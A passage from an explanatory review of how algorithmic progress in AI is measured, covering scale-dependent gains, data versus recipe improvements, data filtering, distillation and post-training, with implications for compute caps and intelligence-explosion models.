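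Evidence from other studies is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol, who also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in speech models. They cite another comparison, by Bansal and colleagues, that included LSTM–Transformer hybrids and found little difference in how performance improved with more data.

They deliberately left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. One of these, the xLSTM, is competitive with Transformers according to *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), although the best xLSTM for a given compute budget has more parameters than the best Transformer. This suggests that much of the 352× reflects the weakness of the plain LSTM, and that an improved LSTM could have achieved part of the gain. It doesn't undermine the historical estimate, because nobody had an xLSTM in 2012.

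Other choices may make the total too low. All the runs used sequences of only 128 tokens, so they couldn't measure gains from inventions that help models handle long texts. Byrnes thinks those inventions are probably very important, and he was puzzled that an earlier version of the paper could account for nearly all of the 22,000× without them. The revised total leaves a gap of about 6.5×, and these inventions could explain part of it. Gundlach's team suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small improvements could also contribute.

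The study covers the period up to 2023, and its treatment of mixture-of-experts may not hold for later models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, cites two papers in which the gain from this design grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. The two estimates are badly inconsistent, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but both are well above the assumed 2×. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling the number of experts may depend on scale, but say that these fall outside the period they studied. The higher figures can't replace the 2× in the 2023 total, but they suggest that scale-dependent gains didn't end with the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

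A gain can also shrink with scale. Forethought mentions a paper claiming that filtering training data helps at low compute, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### Progress as a residual

Studies that fit an equation to published models count whatever compute fails to explain as algorithmic progress. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't account for. They call this the Solow residual. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the standard assumption for AI as

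C = A · T

Here C is capability, T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. An analyst who knows C and T can calculate A as C/T.

They contrast this with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose algorithm quality A stays at 1,000. When training compute T is 100, capability C is 100 × 100, or 10,000, and C/T is 100. If compute rises to 1,000, capability rises to a million and C/T rises to 1,000. An analyst who measures algorithmic progress by C/T would report a tenfold improvement, although A never changed. If compute had stayed at 100, even a far better algorithm would not have raised capability.

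Gundlach's measured rise from 7.9× to 29× is good evidence against the standard formula at small scales, but how wrong the formula is for the largest models depends on the extrapolation. Cunningham and colleagues go further and say that Gundlach's results show "conclusively" that the formula is wrong.

Forethought concludes that if many gains need scale, capping the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress. One proposal for such a cap is based on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, which would steadily weaken any cap. Using the older version of Gundlach's totals, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A cap would then stay effective for longer than its designers expect, and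 there would be less need to restrict research itself.

However, past inventions may be a poor guide to what researchers would find under a compute cap. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods that make small runs efficient, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought also acknowledges that larger scales could make new kinds of improvement possible, so slower past progress at fixed compute doesn't necessarily mean slower progress in the future.

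### What depends on the choice of rate

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems could speed up AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without more compute or more human researchers. The model requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, and also to become cheaper to run quickly enough on the tasks it already does. For the second condition, efficiency must grow faster than research effort, which Tadepalli puts at 0.86 log points a year, based on staff growth at leading laboratories. (A rate of 1 log point a year means multiplying by about 2.7 each year.)

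The efficiency rate combines four estimates:

| Estimate | Log points per year | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed test score, adjusted for hardware | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for ImageNet models | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |
| Scale-independent gains from Gundlach and colleagues | 0.09 | 1.1× | 1/6 |

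The weighted average is 0.92, just above the threshold. When Tadepalli drew all the model's inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of draws. He says this share is not the probability of such an acceleration. Knowing the efficiency rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. The acceleration never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the draws in the fastest fifth.

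The 0.09 is the 2.6× from Gundlach's study spread over 11 years, so it leaves out the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. That is hard to justify even in a model that holds compute fixed, because fixing compute stops a scale-dependent gain from growing but doesn't remove it. The same inventions would have produced about 0.27 log points a year if compute had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP from 2012 to 2023, and 0.74 if it had stayed at the 2023 level. Replacing the 0.09 with either number would raise the weighted average only to 0.95 or 1.03, because half the weight is on the price estimate. But if Gundlach's study were the only source, the efficiency condition would fail at both scales.

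## Better data and post-training counted as better algorithms

Hernandez and Brown trained all their ImageNet networks on the same images, but most estimates for language models compare models trained on different data as well as with different methods, and count the whole saving in compute as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that this term is misleading, because much of the improvement not explained by added compute comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic (model-written) text, much of it aimed at particular tasks.

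In his survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely accepted this argument, though he wasn't sure the numbers added up. When his team had tried to break down progress in language models by source, most of it seemed to come from using data more efficiently. He considers that weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

### Why researchers compare datasets with benchmarks

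Gundlach's team could compare designs by loss because all their models trained on the same text. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets because a model predicts text better when it has trained on similar text. For example, a model trained on encyclopaedia articles has an advantage on Wikipedia.

Better data can be counted as better algorithms even when every model is tested on the same text. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample from its own codebase, measured before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute, better methods or a larger share of code in the training data could each produce such a fall, and the loss figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

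Researchers therefore usually compare datasets by benchmark scores, but developers can choose data that suits the benchmark. Suppose ten times more compute raises a test score by 5 points, and adding practice questions to the training data raises it by 10. The measured gain from the practice questions is then 100×. If they add only 1 point on other tasks, where ten times more compute also adds 5, the gain there is about 1.6×. A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* also noted that test questions leak into training data over time, though this was probably not a big factor. Scher accepted both problems as important limitations.

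### Separating data from model recipes

A 2026 experiment measured the two contributions separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published model recipe (the network design and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The first dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, whose makers filtered a far larger collection with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

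The researchers trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with the same tokenizer and text length throughout. At each budget they looked for the best model size, then scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. To calculate a gain, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or dataset matched the older one's score.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0× (1.51× per year), and six years of better recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× per year). Multiplying the two totals gives 44×, which matches the 2020 figure only by coincidence, but changing both together gave only about 15× (1.57× per year). The contribution of each therefore depends on which is changed first. With the newest data already in place, the newest recipe adds only about 1.25×, whereas the newest data adds about 4× to the newest recipe.

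In the same experiment, the researchers trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. But the compute gains from recipes and data need not multiply, even if their effects on scores add up perfectly.

In an invented example, an old recipe with old data scores 40 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 46 at 10¹⁸ and 50 at 10¹⁹. Better data adds 4 points at every budget, and so does a better recipe. Either one alone reaches 50 with 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 10¹⁹, a gain of 10×. Together they add 8 points, so they reach 50 at the budget where the old combination scored 42, about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The combined gain is about 46×, less than the 100× from multiplying the two separate gains, because the curve is steeper at low budgets and a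 smaller increase in compute adds 4 points there. Gains multiply exactly only if the score rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute and each improvement adds the same number of points at every budget.

The researchers expect their 1.57× estimate to be too low for the field as a whole. Their runs were too small to show the full benefit of scale-dependent methods, and their context lengths were too short to test methods for long texts. The study also left out better tokenizers, synthetic data and new text written by experts. The published error bars understate the uncertainty in the recipe gains, because the researchers tuned the learning rate but few other settings.

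The choice of benchmarks also mattered. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Most of that material probably does little to help with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and a coding test might have ranked the datasets differently.

The researchers think model research mainly made larger training runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable, running out of memory or taking too long. A compute-equivalent gain measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't capture that benefit, because the older recipes still work at that size. The researchers therefore don't conclude that work on models mattered less than work on data.

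### Whether better data still helps at larger scale

Earlier experiments also showed large gains from better data alone. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the training recipe at each of several model sizes and varied only the dataset. It started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its best method used a simple classifier to keep the 10% of cleaned documents that most resembled written instructions and popular explanations.

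When Li's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of this data, it scored 44.1 on a set of 22 tasks. The same model trained on twice as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset, scored 41.9. The better dataset was therefore equivalent to more than doubling the compute. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, because the scores rose slightly when the team removed text that overlapped with two of the benchmarks.

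The paper's best-known comparison isolates the effect of data less well. A larger run came close to Meta's Llama 3 8B on general language tasks with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta had trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model of that size. Developers often do this to get a small model that is cheap to run, so some of the 6.6× probably reflects that choice rather than better data. Li's team also acknowledged that their models were weaker at code and mathematics.

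The best datasets at small scale were usually also the best at larger scale. For ten datasets, the correlation between scores at 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84. However, every run drew on a pool of text many times larger than it needed, so strict filtering didn't require training on the same documents more than once.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering helps when text is scarce. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes for many passes on the filtered and unfiltered text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any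 filtered version. Large models even learned something from web pages whose words were in random order.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger samples and projected that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. This suggests that the 12× gain from data could shrink as compute grows faster than the supply of text. But 10³⁰ FLOP is some 2,000 times the compute of the largest run they cite, so the projection doesn't suggest that filtering is already useless at the frontier. *TBDFiltering* (2026) still found a clear benefit on eight tasks for models trained on 172 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues also relied mainly on loss, and they cite another study in which filtering improved benchmark scores without improving loss on high-quality text.

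### Leaving out the teacher's compute

Distillation can inflate the measured gain because researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small "student" model, not the larger "teacher" it learns from. Suppose a teacher takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and a student then reaches the same performance with 10²³. The recorded gain is 100×, although the two runs together used slightly more compute than the teacher alone.

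Distillation saves compute for a company that can use another developer's teacher model, so it belongs in an estimate of catch-up progress. But it does not let that company reach performance levels nobody has reached before. Multiplying the compute of the largest training runs by a gain that includes distillation would therefore overstate effective compute at the frontier.

An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, by Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), reports that the model kept 97% of BERT's score on a set of language tasks with 40% fewer parameters. They trained it on the same text as BERT, using eight chips for about 90 hours. Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3% of BERT's, a reduction of more than 30×. The reduction at equal performance would be slightly smaller, since DistilBERT scored 77.0 and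 BERT 79.5.

Sanh's team also initialized the student with every second layer of the trained BERT. When they used random starting weights instead, the score fell by 3.7 points, more than when they removed any one part of the training signal. The student therefore benefited directly from BERT's earlier training, but the 3% figure leaves out the compute used for that training.

Synthetic data causes the same problem when a larger model writes the text. The problem can be hard to correct for, because developers may mix several sources and models can learn from each other. DeepSeek-V3, for example, learned partly from a version of the company's reasoning model R1 that was built on an earlier DeepSeek model. Still, distillation and synthetic data probably don't explain all the fast estimates. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude models trained in these ways and found very rapid progress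 anyway.

### Gains from post-training

Post-training can greatly improve a model without changing the loss it reached in pretraining, its main pass over text. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward.

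Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for such improvements, mainly because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training. Even for DeepSeek's R1, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* relies on an outside estimate that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million. Anthropic has given a figure of 3× per year for post-training, but called it informal and didn't explain it. According to Forethought, no study has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. The gain may be small in weak models, which rarely solve a problem and so give the training few successes to reinforce.

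Researchers have instead estimated the gain from individual techniques. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. From this curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Across several models and three science and mathematics benchmarks, the gain was roughly 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×.

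This comparison is meant to hold the underlying model fixed, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed which model o1 started from. It also doesn't control for the compute used to answer each question. In a similar comparison of two Claude models, extended thinking made the output 10 to 20 times longer. Reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total gain was 10×, training alone accounted for about 3×. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed no improvement from reasoning.

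Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made similar estimates for older techniques, using results from other papers. Most gains were above 5× and some were above 20×, which Epoch AI summarises as usually 5× to 30×. Some of these techniques involve no training at all:

| Technique | Gain | Added training compute | Compute per answer |
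|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26× on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20× on some benchmarks, none in translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10× | 2.5% | 1× |
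| Training on human demonstrations and ratings | More than 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | 1× |

Davidson's team compared a smaller model that used the technique with a larger one that didn't. The two should otherwise differ only in pretraining compute, but in 2 of the 13 estimates they came from different families, with different designs or training data. Even within a family, the larger model was sometimes poorly trained for its size. That made extra compute look less useful and inflated the gain from step-by-step reasoning, which was much smaller when they used data from newer models. A very large gain can also mean that pretraining does little to improve performance on the task. Their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million× on a mathematics benchmark for a model that was trained on carefully cleaned scientific papers and chose its answer by a vote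 among many attempts, a type of result they considered implausible.

These figures are one-off gains, each measured at a single scale and often on a benchmark that the technique's inventors chose, so they can't be converted into a yearly rate. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when developers combine techniques for the same task, but they had too little data to test this. Their one example of a long series of additions is DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode, where six changes together produced a gain of only about 6×.
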